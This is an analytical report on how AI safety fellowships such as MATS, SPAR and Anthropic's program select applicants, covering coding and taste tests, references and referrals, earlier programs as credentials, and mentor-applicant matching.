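Applicants can't delegate a live conversation as easily. The same applicant had a 25-minute interview for OpenAI's stream, which included a presentation on a paper sent the day before. The interviewer then brought up one of the applicant's written answers, which the applicant was not prepared to discuss. A program that uses interviews to check authorship should expect some honest people to have trouble discussing their own work, particularly if they wrote it weeks earlier.

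### Changes for autumn 2026 and winter 2027

For autumn 2026, the overview of the unsigned analysis recommended dropping the CodeSignal assessment or giving it less weight, and cutting the taste test from two parts to one.

The second proposal would save time and appears to lose little, since scores on the two parts have a correlation of 0.64 and the first part alone predicts ranking as well as the total does. However, a shorter test is normally less reliable. The standard formula for doubling a test's length, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives a reliability of about 0.78 for the full test, compared with 0.64 for a single part. Whether this loss matters depends on whether the score decides who advances or is one of many inputs.

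In autumn, MATS centrally gave the applicant the new coding test and a taste test before any mentor review. Each took about an hour and a half. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores others had posted online. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, but they still got an offer. The low score was therefore not disqualifying, although one case can't show how much it hurt.

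Autumn applicants had about a week to complete the tests and apply to streams. One applicant spent 20 to 25 hours on stream answers, several times as long as on the tests. For winter 2027, MATS requires empirical applicants to first complete one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and only those who advance apply to streams. People who do badly on the tests avoid the most time-consuming part of the application, but they lose the chance to persuade a mentor with a good research idea.

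MATS still uses coding tests. The winter assessment takes three to five hours, at least twice as long as the autumn one took this applicant. One complaint about the old test was that it did not predict performance. A longer test might, because it can be closer to real engineering, but MATS has not published evidence that it does.

The new reasoning test takes far less of each applicant's time. If as many people apply as in summer 2026, they will spend about 730 hours on it in total, and MATS tells them they need no specialized preparation. Because the test requires no research background, it could help MATS notice able newcomers who would lose points on the composite for having less relevant experience, if MATS uses high scores to advance people as well as low scores to reject them.

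## References, referrals and community ties

An applicant's connections can affect selection in three ways. A reference is an assessment a program requests from someone who knows the applicant's work (the referee). A referral happens earlier, when someone suggests a person to a program or persuades them to apply. Prior acquaintance means a mentor already knows the applicant and doesn't need anyone else's opinion.

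Referrals affect who applies. Programs read references at different stages, and that determines when they count. Prior acquaintance matters mainly when mentors list their preferred applicants, though it can also help someone who was rejected in central review. The application pages of MATS, Constellation, Anthropic and OpenAI describe no separate route for referred applicants, so it is hard to tell how much referrals matter there.

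### What programs ask for

Some programs check references early. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic checked references during the initial application stage, before any technical assessment. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the same order for the autumn cohort. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a "referral check", presumably of references, in the second of four stages, alongside the coding test.

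MATS contacts referees only in the second stage, and only for selected candidates. It sends referees its own questions, so they don't have to write a letter. OpenAI also asks for reference contacts, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reported that it required letters. The difference matters to applicants because asking a busy professor to write a letter is a bigger request than asking to list them as a contact.

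Programs also prefer certain referees. MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers, professors or reputable professionals are significant signals of fit. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its network if they can. Constellation also manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship, and OpenAI directs applicants' questions to a Constellation address, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a preference for referees from that network.

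### Referees and rankings at MATS

Applicants for summer 2026 could list up to two referees, and software sorted them by type of employer. The page *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* in the unsigned analysis reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the other applicants.

The rest include 412 people with no reference on file, many of whom had been screened out early. Streams ranked only three of them. Excluding all 412 raises the 7.2% to 8.9%. The table's last column makes the same correction for other types of referee. It is calculated from the page's counts and covers applicants who had references, but none of that type.

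| Referee's employer | Applicants | Ranked | Ranked, other references only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| University, social science or humanities | 223 | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
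| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

The difference is large only in the first and last rows. According to the page's text, government and industry referees are associated with lower ranking rates, but its table shows this only for referees from industries other than AI.

Experience is harder to correct for than missing references. Someone with a referee at an AI safety organization has probably worked with that organization, and so has relevant experience, which also raises the composite score. The page presents a regression as a test of what references add to other features, but the model it describes includes only the types and number of references, so it can't separate the effect of a reference from the effect of the experience that led to it.

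Early screening seems to explain little of why applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization were ranked more often. In the whole pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of unranked ones had such a referee. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, which gives 0.58. Among Empirical applicants who reached mentors, the AUC is 0.57 (interval 0.53 to 0.61), whereas the composite score's AUC falls much further between the full pool and the mentor stage. Mentors therefore seem to prefer applicants with such a referee, or something that goes with having one.

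Even so, 140 of the 189 ranked applicants had no referee from an AI safety organization. The analysis recorded who the referees were but not what they wrote, so a lukewarm reference counts the same as an enthusiastic one. Its overview still recommends showing mentors a flag for AI safety referees. Mentors can already read the references, and a flag might lead them to give more weight to where a referee works than to what the referee wrote.

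### Whether these fellows did better

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the winter 2026 cohort, the only cohort with both referee types and mentor evaluations on file. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentor evaluations, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. The page gives no confidence interval, but if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the interval for the difference runs from roughly -0.1 to 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

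The difference was larger, and in the opposite direction, for the 40 fellows with a referee from university AI research. They averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for everyone else, although MATS includes professors among the referees it recommends. The page compares small groups across several types of referee, so one or two odd results are to be expected.

For 59 of the fellows, the analysis could also test whether having an AI safety referee helped predict mentor evaluations beyond the scores from central review. Those scores alone explained 18.3% of the variance in the evaluations, and adding the referee left the figure at 18.3%. According to the analysis, central review had already captured most of the information. This is plausible, because reviewers had scored applicants' motivation for AI safety. But the page doesn't give the difference in ratings between the fellows in this group with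 such a referee and those without, and it may have been small to begin with.

The evaluations themselves may favor people with ties to the field. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, each score is the average of four ratings: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. A fellow who already knew the community could score higher on the last two without being a better researcher.

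### Experiments on referral hiring

Economists have a similar problem when they study workers recommended by existing employees. Suppose recommended workers produce two more units a day than their résumés predict, and an employer who knows this hires anyone it expects to produce at least ten. The employer will hire recommended people whose résumés predict only eight. The weakest hires with and without recommendations will both produce ten units, so the recommendation will look worthless even though it was informative.

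Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this by doing the hiring themselves on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. They hired experienced workers in the Philippines and asked them to recommend others. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of other workers to apply, and hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less. Of those invited, 68% of the recommended workers and 6% of the others applied, so referrals can considerably change the applicant pool before any selection.

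In an experiment by Pallais and Sands, recommended and non-recommended workers answered questions about an airline's website every other day for 12 days. The recommended workers performed better and were less likely to quit, and their résumés would not have predicted the difference. Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered both groups work at a new firm where none of the recommenders worked, and the recommended workers again did better. The recommendations therefore contained information about the workers, and the advantage didn't depend on having a friend at the firm.

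Pressure from the referrer made little difference to workers' performance. Some referrers received regular reports on the person they had recommended and had reason to think that poor work would hurt their own chances of promotion. The workers they recommended did not do significantly better than those whose referrers received no reports.

These results come from short, routine, low-paid tasks that are very different from research. Evidence from ordinary employers is more mixed. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, studied nine large firms in call centers, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to be hired than others with similar skills. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, though they had fewer trucking accidents and produced more patents. Referred workers also tend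 to stay longer, but Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, notes that studies disagree on whether this difference shrinks over time.

Rewarding people for referrals can lower the quality of the candidates they refer. When Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programs at randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain, larger bonuses brought in more referrals but weaker ones. The programs reduced staff turnover by 15%, mainly because employees who had not been referred also stayed longer. The best-supported explanation is that employees valued having a say in hiring. A fellowship that asks its alumni for names may not get the same benefit.

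### Mentors who already know the applicant

Prior acquaintance is more strongly associated with ranking at MATS than any type of referee. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 23 applicants in summer 2026 who had already been through one mentor's training. Streams ranked 13 of them (57%), three times the rate for all Empirical applicants at the mentor stage. The 23 applicants' composite scores were about average for that stage, and those who had failed central review did as well as those who had passed it.

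With 23 people, the interval runs from 37% to 74%. The group had also been selected for the training, so knowing the mentor may explain only part of the result. The ranking rate can't show whether the mentor had learned something important about these applicants or just preferred people they already knew.

Another experiment by Pallais and Sands suggests that people may also work better with someone they know. Pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement, and each partner had different instructions about its content. Recommended workers submitted the same slogan as their partner about 71% of the time when paired with their own referrer, and about 34% of the time when paired with somebody else's. Workers without a recommendation did so about 31% of the time with a referrer they didn't know, so in this task knowing one's partner mattered far more than having been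 recommended.

A mentor who chooses a former trainee may have a more productive summer even if the trainee is no better a researcher than the other applicants. That benefits the project, but the program also has to consider how well the fellow would do elsewhere and how much an equally able applicant with no ties to the mentor would gain from the position.

### Known standards and closed networks

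The best argument for relying on trusted referees is that they have seen the applicant work and the reader knows their standards. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the field's talent needs. It concluded that the dominant hiring signal is direct experience of working with someone, backed by a reference from a person whose standards are known. According to MATS, this is because senior researchers have little time to supervise, so organizations can't risk hiring mistakes. Interviewees thought generic academic references were of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant.

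Praise from a strict referee is much stronger evidence than the same praise from a generous one. Suppose a tenth of applicants are outstanding. A strict referee calls 80% of outstanding people exceptional, and 5% of everyone else. Praise from this referee raises the chance that an applicant is outstanding from 10% to 64%. A generous referee calls 95% of outstanding people exceptional, and 80% of everyone else, so the same praise raises the chance only to 12%. A reader who considers both kinds of referee equally common, and can't tell them apart, should put the chance at 19%.

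The same calculation is also an argument against relying on references. An outstanding applicant whose strict referee is unknown to the program gets credit for 19% instead of 64%. Only 11% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had a referee from an AI safety organization. Getting such a referee usually takes an earlier fellowship or job in the field, or living near people who work in it.

Networks can also perpetuate themselves. The 11% of applicants with such a referee made up 26% of those the streams ranked. Every fellow then gains a mentor who can vouch for them, and some later become referees and mentors. Each mentor's decision may be sensible given what they know, but together these decisions can keep out capable people who started without contacts. Pallais and Sands make a similar point about the wider labor market, where people find more than half of jobs through informal connections.

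The talent report is weaker evidence about fellowships than about employers, because the employers it describes want people who need minimal supervision, whereas fellowships exist to supervise people. The report also summarizes impressions from organizations that MATS selected, and MATS would benefit if employers relied on its mentors' evaluations. A program that mainly admits applicants whom trusted researchers already recommend may help people who would have entered the field without it.

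### Limiting the advantage of connections

One remedy is to read references late, as MATS does. If early reviewers don't see the referees' names either, a famous referee can't get a weak application through the first stage. Reading references late also saves referees' time. Contacting two referees for every applicant in summer 2026 would have meant about 4,400 requests, compared with about 1,600 for the 804 people who reached mentors. But if references then decide who gets in, reading them late only postpones the advantage of having a famous referee. Mentors could grade each application before opening the references, which would also show how often a reference changes their minds.

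Programs could ask referees they don't know how many people they have supervised in similar work, and where the applicant ranks among them. Referees might still exaggerate, but a rank such as "third of 40" is easier to interpret than praise such as "brilliant".

Programs can also consider an applicant's work directly. The MATS Residency asks for a work sample alongside two references, and lets referees vouch for the applicant's contribution if the work is confidential or collaborative. Pallais and Sands suggest that other ways of showing ability may help workers without connections. They cite research on oDesk in which belonging to an agency helped inexperienced freelancers get hired but mattered less once they had ratings from previous employers. A work sample can't fully replace a recommendation, though, because the recommendations were useful partly for predicting whether people would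 keep working, which is hard to judge from one finished paper.

The talent report's proposals would give more people trusted references. It suggests that mentors complete a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors are little known, but not people who never got a place. Some interviewees also suggested four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four to five times as many candidates as current fellowships do. These trials would give candidates with no connections a chance to become known, provided they could spare the four weeks.

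Programs can also reach people outside the AI safety community before selection begins. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised Nanda's stream on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. Readers of such a list may have the right skills but no friends in AI safety to tell them about the program.

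## Earlier courses and fellowships as credentials

Many applicants meet their first AI safety referee in an earlier program, which they also list on their résumé. That entry could be evidence of what they learned there, or only that the program selected them.

### The usual sequence

People in the field often describe AI safety programs as a ladder. A newcomer takes an introductory course such as BlueDot's, then joins a part-time project through SPAR or attends a bootcamp such as ARENA, and later applies to a full-time fellowship such as MATS. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post last updated in September 2026, sorts several dozen programs into four stages of readiness. The lowest stage has no admission process and includes hackathons, reading groups and self-study. The second stage consists of introductory courses, the third of programs that offer a first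 research project, and the highest of competitive fellowships such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's.

The order is approximate. The post's author used Claude to find programs and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". One commenter objected to grouping SPAR and AI Safety Camp with ERA, and would separate part-time unpaid programs from full-time paid ones. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* maps a similar path and also warns readers not to take each organization's position literally.

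People also skip stages or take them out of order. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* suggests applying to competitive fellowships straight after an introductory course, to see whether one can get in. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, which include SPAR, though some may have done a fellowship in between. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS, so people sometimes do a supposedly earlier program after later ones.

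### What programs ask for

SPAR requires no research experience and reports that many successful participants had none. LASR Labs has no specific requirements either, and its past participants include chemistry and physics PhDs who had never worked directly on AI safety. It expects successful applicants to have some of the experience on a list that includes relevant research, work with language models and a PhD, but does not mention AI safety courses or fellowships. Pivotal Research tells applicants that a strong match with a mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

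MATS comes closer to expecting applicants to have completed an earlier program, since its ideal applicant knows as much as a BlueDot graduate. For summer 2025, however, MATS would admit people who had not taken the introductory alignment course if they completed it before the training phase.

MATS advises applicants to gain research experience through programs such as SPAR or PIBBSS (a fellowship aimed at PhD-level researchers) and technical skills through bootcamps such as ARENA or ML4Good. It also recommends doing independent projects and publishing the results. The introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, describes some tangible research output as effectively required. An earlier program may therefore help mainly by giving applicants a project to show, in which case those who can produce one alone need it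 less.

MATS also says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. If most successful applicants followed its advice, SPAR and the bootcamps would themselves become a traditional pipeline.

### How many fellows came through another program

The best available count suggests that this has not happened. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships to record which other AI safety programs they had done. The table shows the five largest groups.

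| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another program before | Did another program after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15%) | 15 (7%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (13%) | 12 (10%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (10%) | 17 (20%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (12%) | 10 (15%) |
| Talos (European AI policy) | 62 | 11 (18%) | 12 (19%) |
| All nine fellowships | 647 | 80 (12%) | 72 (11%) |

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another program before MATS as after it, while the pattern was reversed for ERA fellows. This is consistent with MATS coming late in the sequence and ERA somewhat earlier. The most common direct moves to or from MATS involved SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). In governance, 13 people moved directly between GovAI and ERA.

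The author concludes that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual stream of programs. The true share of fellows who had done an earlier program is probably higher than 12%, because people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn. But even if half of those who had done one left it out, the share would be about 25%, still a minority. The author estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. The figures in the "after" column are also too low, since current fellows have not had time to do anything else.

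None of this shows how many fellows had taken an introductory course. Such courses are not among the most common links, perhaps because few people list a short online course on their profile.

### What a completed program can show

ARENA evaluates its bootcamp by whether it finds high-quality participants, teaches them machine learning skills, integrates them into the AI safety community and speeds up their move into the field. The first three might also lead a later program to value ARENA on a résumé, because the applicant may have been able on arrival, learned skills during the bootcamp, or come to know the people and ideas of the field.

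Economists call a credential a signal when its value comes from what it reveals about a person and not from anything the person learned. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a workshop, and 200 of them would make good researchers. The workshop accepts 60 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800. The organizers then cancel it before anyone learns anything. Even so, 60% of those accepted would make good researchers, compared with 20% of all applicants and about 16% of those rejected. Fellowship staff who knew nothing else about their applicants would do well to prefer those the workshop had accepted.

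In practice, a fellowship knows a good deal about its applicants. If it asks the same questions as the workshop and grades the answers the same way, the workshop's decision adds little information. The decision adds more if the workshop observed something the fellowship can't, such as how people respond to a difficult interview. Relying on the workshop's name also repeats its mistakes. The workshop turned away 140 of the 200 good researchers, and other good researchers never applied because they hadn't heard of it or couldn't attend.

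The example also shows why a program's successful alumni are weak evidence that its teaching works. The cancelled workshop could truthfully report that its alumni did almost four times as well as the people it rejected. A better test would compare people a program barely accepted with people it barely rejected.

Finishing a SPAR project is fair evidence of persistence, because projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week and most participants have to fit them around work or study without a stipend. Finishing a residential fellowship that pays a stipend and covers housing is weaker evidence, because fellows have less reason to quit.

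Knowledge is the easiest of these qualities to test directly, so it is the weakest reason to rely on a credential. A fellowship that wants applicants to understand the main arguments about AI risk can ask about them, and someone who learned them from freely available readings would do as well as a course graduate. Familiarity with the community is harder to interpret, because it may help a fellow start quickly but also depends on where people live and whom they know.

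### Prior engagement at MATS

Applicants' earlier AI safety activity only weakly predicted whether MATS's streams ranked them in summer 2026. In the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, the AUC was 0.53 for the number of kinds of activity and 0.60 for years of engagement.

Among Empirical applicants who reached mentors, the AUCs for being ranked fall to 0.52 for the number of kinds of engagement and 0.57 for years of engagement. Years had almost no relation to whether a stream took an initial interest in these applicants (AUC 0.51). The figures for years exclude the many applicants who gave no usable answer, probably including those with no history to report. They therefore mostly compare people with shorter and longer involvement, rather than newcomers with everyone else.

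These results don't show that earlier programs are worthless to applicants, because someone can have a high count from joining many introductory activities without getting further.

An earlier program may matter more for its effect on the composite score's relevance multiplier. If a SPAR project changed a physicist's experience from distant to directly relevant, a research-skills grade of 3 would add 0.60 more points to the composite. It is unknown whether the grading models treat such projects this way, but one well-chosen project could plausibly help more than several courses.

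An error in the application form prevents a reliable comparison of particular programs. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw the detailed questions about structured courses, and those who ticked "structured course" saw the questions about research programs. Their answers about specific programs are unreliable unless they ticked both, so the value of listing BlueDot, SPAR, ARENA or any other named program on a MATS application remains unknown. Restricting the comparison to people who ticked both would avoid the error but exclude anyone who had done only a course or only a research program. MATS might do better to extract program names from applicants' résumés.

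It is also unknown whether fellows who came through other programs perform better once admitted. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicts mentors' ratings from education, coding scores and reviewers' grades, but doesn't include participation in earlier programs. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* also leaves it out. Reviewers' grades for AI safety motivation may partly reflect earlier participation, but they can't isolate its effect.

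### What alumni say helped them

Alumni's own accounts are another way to compare signaling with learning. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports 123 responses to MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. According to its summary, alumni credit connections and a stronger résumé more than new skills. The overview of the cross-cohort analyses repeats this.

| What alumni credited | Responses |
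|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer. The summary is right only if one adds together the answers about résumés, connections and references, which total 75. That compares three answers with one and may count some people more than once. If the survey had listed coding, experimental design and writing separately, skills might have had the larger total. The gap between 32 and 30 is also too small to mean much. These alumni seem to have valued the credential about as much as the training.

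Alumni chose whether to answer, so those who are still engaged with the field or have done well in it are probably overrepresented. MATS had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026, so roughly a quarter responded. The employment data don't help estimate the size of this bias, because they implausibly list all 18 respondents from the latest group at frontier AI companies and 94% of the same people at AI safety organizations.

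Alumni may also misjudge what helped them. Someone who got a job after MATS can't tell whether the résumé impressed the employer or the skills that the fellowship improved did. The distinction matters more to funders than to the person hired. If MATS only made good candidates easier to recognize, employers would save time and might make better choices, but the training would not add to the field's research ability.

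MATS advises people who mainly want an academic credential or a résumé signal to reconsider applying. This advice is reasonable, but it can't prevent a program with a low acceptance rate from becoming a credential.

### Repeat participation

If programs treat earlier fellowships as evidence of ability, the same people may get places repeatedly. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* describes it as inefficient that over 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programs in 2026. If 12% of them had done another program first, as in the LinkedIn data, about 240 to 300 would be repeat participants. A commenter on the LinkedIn study reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS itself.

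The same commenter didn't think this was particularly bad and compared it to students doing several internships before graduating. Kidd has argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. If a person needs six months of supervision to become employable, splitting those months between two people may leave neither employable. In that case, successive programs are a sensible way to finish the training.

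Kidd also wrote that fellows with earlier AI safety research experience generally considered MATS significantly better than their other options, or critical for finding collaborators. This shows that they benefited, at least in their own view, but not that they benefited more than the applicants they displaced would have.

A repeat participant takes a place from someone else only when a program is full. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. MATS, however, put 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026 after streams had ranked them, so each experienced fellow took a place that a mentor was willing to give to someone else.

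Extensions weaken the case for a second fellowship because programs can keep developing a fellow without a new application. About 75% of MATS fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, and Pivotal accepted about 90% of extensions in a recent cohort. A second fellowship still makes sense for someone who wants to change research areas or whose first mentor was a poor match. Another commenter suspected that some fellows return mainly for the funding, in which case a grant would support them without taking up a mentor's time.

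A program could treat an earlier fellowship as evidence of ability without repeatedly favoring the same people. It could ask former fellows what they expect to gain from another fellowship, and give the place to the newcomer when two applicants look equally strong.

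## Selection by mentors and matching to projects

At many programs, a mentor decides whether to take a former fellow or an equally strong newcomer. The program then has to reconcile mentors' choices with one another and with applicants' preferences.

### From application to match

In MATS's winter 2027 round, applicants who pass the early stages choose streams, answer each stream's questions and rank the streams. Mentors then read the applications, often interview or test some applicants, and rank those they would like to work with. MATS decides on offers through a final matching process that uses both sides' rankings. Mentors sometimes consider applicants who did not choose their stream. In an earlier round, a MATS mentor sent a work test to yeedrag, an applicant who had not listed that mentor's stream.

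SPAR gives mentors more control. A mentor proposes a project, writes the application questions, chooses the fellows, and can reject every applicant if nobody fits. Mentors review applications as they arrive, so it helps to apply early. A round has more than 400 fellows and 130 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor, according to Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR*.

Pivotal and AI Safety Camp also connect people to a mentor or project during the application. Anthropic's fellowship selects fellows centrally, with Constellation managing applications and interviews, before project selection and mentor matching. For the first cohort, applications closed on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic planned the matching for March, just before fellows started.

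| Program | What people apply to | When matching happens |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | The program, then streams | Before the offer |
| SPAR | Individual projects | Before the offer |
| Pivotal | The program and individual mentors | Before the offer |
| AI Safety Camp | Individual projects | Before the offer |
| Anthropic | The program | After central selection |
| LASR Labs | The program | After admission |

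When matching comes after admission, no single mentor can keep a person out, and the program can favor people who would suit several projects. But fellows may end up with a project they don't care about. Yeedrag criticized LASR Labs for requiring people to accept a place before they know whether any of the projects will interest them.

### A small matching problem

The standard way to match two groups that have ranked each other is deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant proposes to their favorite mentor. Each mentor keeps the best proposal received so far, without committing to it until the end, and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then propose to the next mentor on their list.

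Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo apply to mentors X and Y, who have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | |
| Ben | X | Y | |
| Cleo | Y | X | |
| Mentor X | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Mentor Y | Ben | Cleo | Ana |

1. Ana and Ben propose to X, and Cleo proposes to Y. X keeps Ana and rejects Ben. Y keeps Cleo for now.
2. Ben proposes to Y, who prefers Ben and lets Cleo go.
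3. Cleo proposes to X, who prefers Ana. Cleo has nobody left to ask, so the process ends.

Ana works with X, Ben works with Y, and Cleo has no place. This result is stable, meaning that no applicant and mentor would both prefer each other to what they got. Ben would prefer X, but X prefers Ana. Cleo would take either mentor, but both mentors prefer the applicant they already have.

If mentors had to commit in the first step, Y would take Cleo and Ben would get no mentor, although Ben wants to work with Y and Y prefers Ben to Cleo. Ben would have done better to ask Y first. Under deferred acceptance, applicants who propose can't gain by misstating their preferences, so they can list mentors in their true order.

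MATS does not name its matching method. A process that uses both sides' rankings could be deferred acceptance, another algorithm, or staff working through the lists by hand.

No matching method can place an applicant whom no mentor lists. Suppose Y has time to interview only Ana and so lists nobody else. Ana still goes to X, which leaves Y without a fellow and Ben and Cleo without places, even though Y would have been happy with either of them. Longer lists prevent this but take mentors more time to prepare.

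The choice of matching algorithm probably matters less at MATS than how many applicants each stream ranks. In summer 2026, the streams in the unsigned analysis made 257 rankings of at most 189 people. That is about 1.4 rankings per person, and most of them were probably ranked by only one stream. An applicant's own preferences can affect the match only if at least two streams rank them.

Of the 108 people who accepted offers that summer, 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three, according to *Stream–applicant matching*. Another 18 joined a stream not on their preference list, often because they had not submitted one. Excluding those 18, the shares rise to 44% and 73%. Both sets of percentages leave out people who declined an offer, some of whom may have declined because they didn't want the stream they got.

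### What different streams reward

*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a page of the unsigned analysis, groups streams by research area and estimates which grades were associated with being ranked in each area. The three largest groups are interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and control and oversight (ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do).

The table converts the page's estimates into odds multipliers. Odds are the chance of being ranked divided by the chance of not being ranked. A multiplier of 2 means that the odds double when a grade is one standard deviation higher and the other grades stay the same.

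| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| People ranked, out of those who applied | 41 of 604 | 60 of 699 | 59 of 627 |

Interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. In capability evaluation streams, applicants with higher soft-skills grades had lower odds of selection. According to the page's text, mathematics skills counted strongly against applicants to control and oversight streams, but its table shows a small positive effect.

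The page gives no confidence intervals, and only about half of the applicants in each group had all the grades needed for the estimates. The interpretability column may therefore be based on only about 20 ranked people. By a rough calculation, the effect of mathematics on interpretability rankings is still too large to be due to chance. The preferences of control and oversight streams are less certain.

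Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite score, so central review may have rejected mathematicians whom interpretability mentors would have wanted. The analysis recommends showing mentors a separate score for each research area. Using these scores in central review might help more, because mentors can't rank applicants who have already been rejected.

Machine-learning engineering has a positive effect in all three groups, although it had zero weight in the pooled analysis of Empirical applicants. This is another reason to keep it in the composite.

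Another page, *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, claims that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the central score. Across 25 streams, the correlation between a stream's ranking and the central score ranges from -0.60 to 0.88. But 21 of the streams ranked ten people or fewer, and correlations from such short lists vary widely by chance. Even if no stream's ranking were related to the central score, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The actual standard deviation is 0.42, so these correlations are not good evidence that streams differ in how closely they follow the score.

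### Whether applying to more streams helps

People who applied to more MATS streams in summer 2026 were generally more likely to be ranked. The first four columns below come from the unsigned analysis. The last column shows the share of applicants who would be ranked if each application had an independent 2.8% chance, the average for that round.

| Streams applied to | People | Average composite | Ranked by at least one | Expected at equal chances |
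|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 4% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 11% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 30% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 40% |
| More than 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 53% |

Stronger applicants did apply to more streams, but the analysis's model doesn't support its conclusion that the number of streams has little effect of its own. When the model includes both the number of streams and the composite, the number of streams has the larger coefficient (0.28 versus 0.19). People who applied to three to five streams also had almost the same average composite as those who applied to one or two, yet streams ranked them more than three times as often.

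The extra applications may not have caused the difference. Someone who applies to a single stream may be less committed or have an unusual background that suits few mentors. The composite was also designed for Empirical applicants, so it is a poor measure of quality for the governance applicants in the table.

Applying to more streams seems to help less after about five, and people who applied to more than 20 did much worse than they would have if every application had the same chance of success. They had probably applied to the most suitable streams first, and may have spent less time on each answer.

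In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. It encourages people to apply to as many as their time and energy allow. This is reasonable advice for someone considering only one or two projects, since an extra application is unlikely to hurt unless it takes time from the others. The benefit of applying to more projects is probably smaller than the gaps between these acceptance rates, because more committed people also apply to more projects.

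Each extra application also takes up a mentor's time. According to the analysis, the added time is small and there is no strong case for a limit. In its data, however, a limit of ten streams per person would have removed about a quarter of all stream applications while affecting 302 of 1,059 people. Some of them might have lost the only stream whose mentors wanted them, although applicants who had to choose would normally drop the least suitable streams first.

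### How mentors are chosen

MATS also selects its mentors, because the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 wanted far more fellows than the program could admit. MATS calls its process a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisers, the advisers help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. This lets MATS make decisions in research areas where its staff are not experts.

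MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. They came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy organizations and grantmakers. Advisers rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, recommended how many fellows each should have, and stated their confidence and any conflicts of interest. They concentrated on their own fields, and the median prospective mentor received four reviews.

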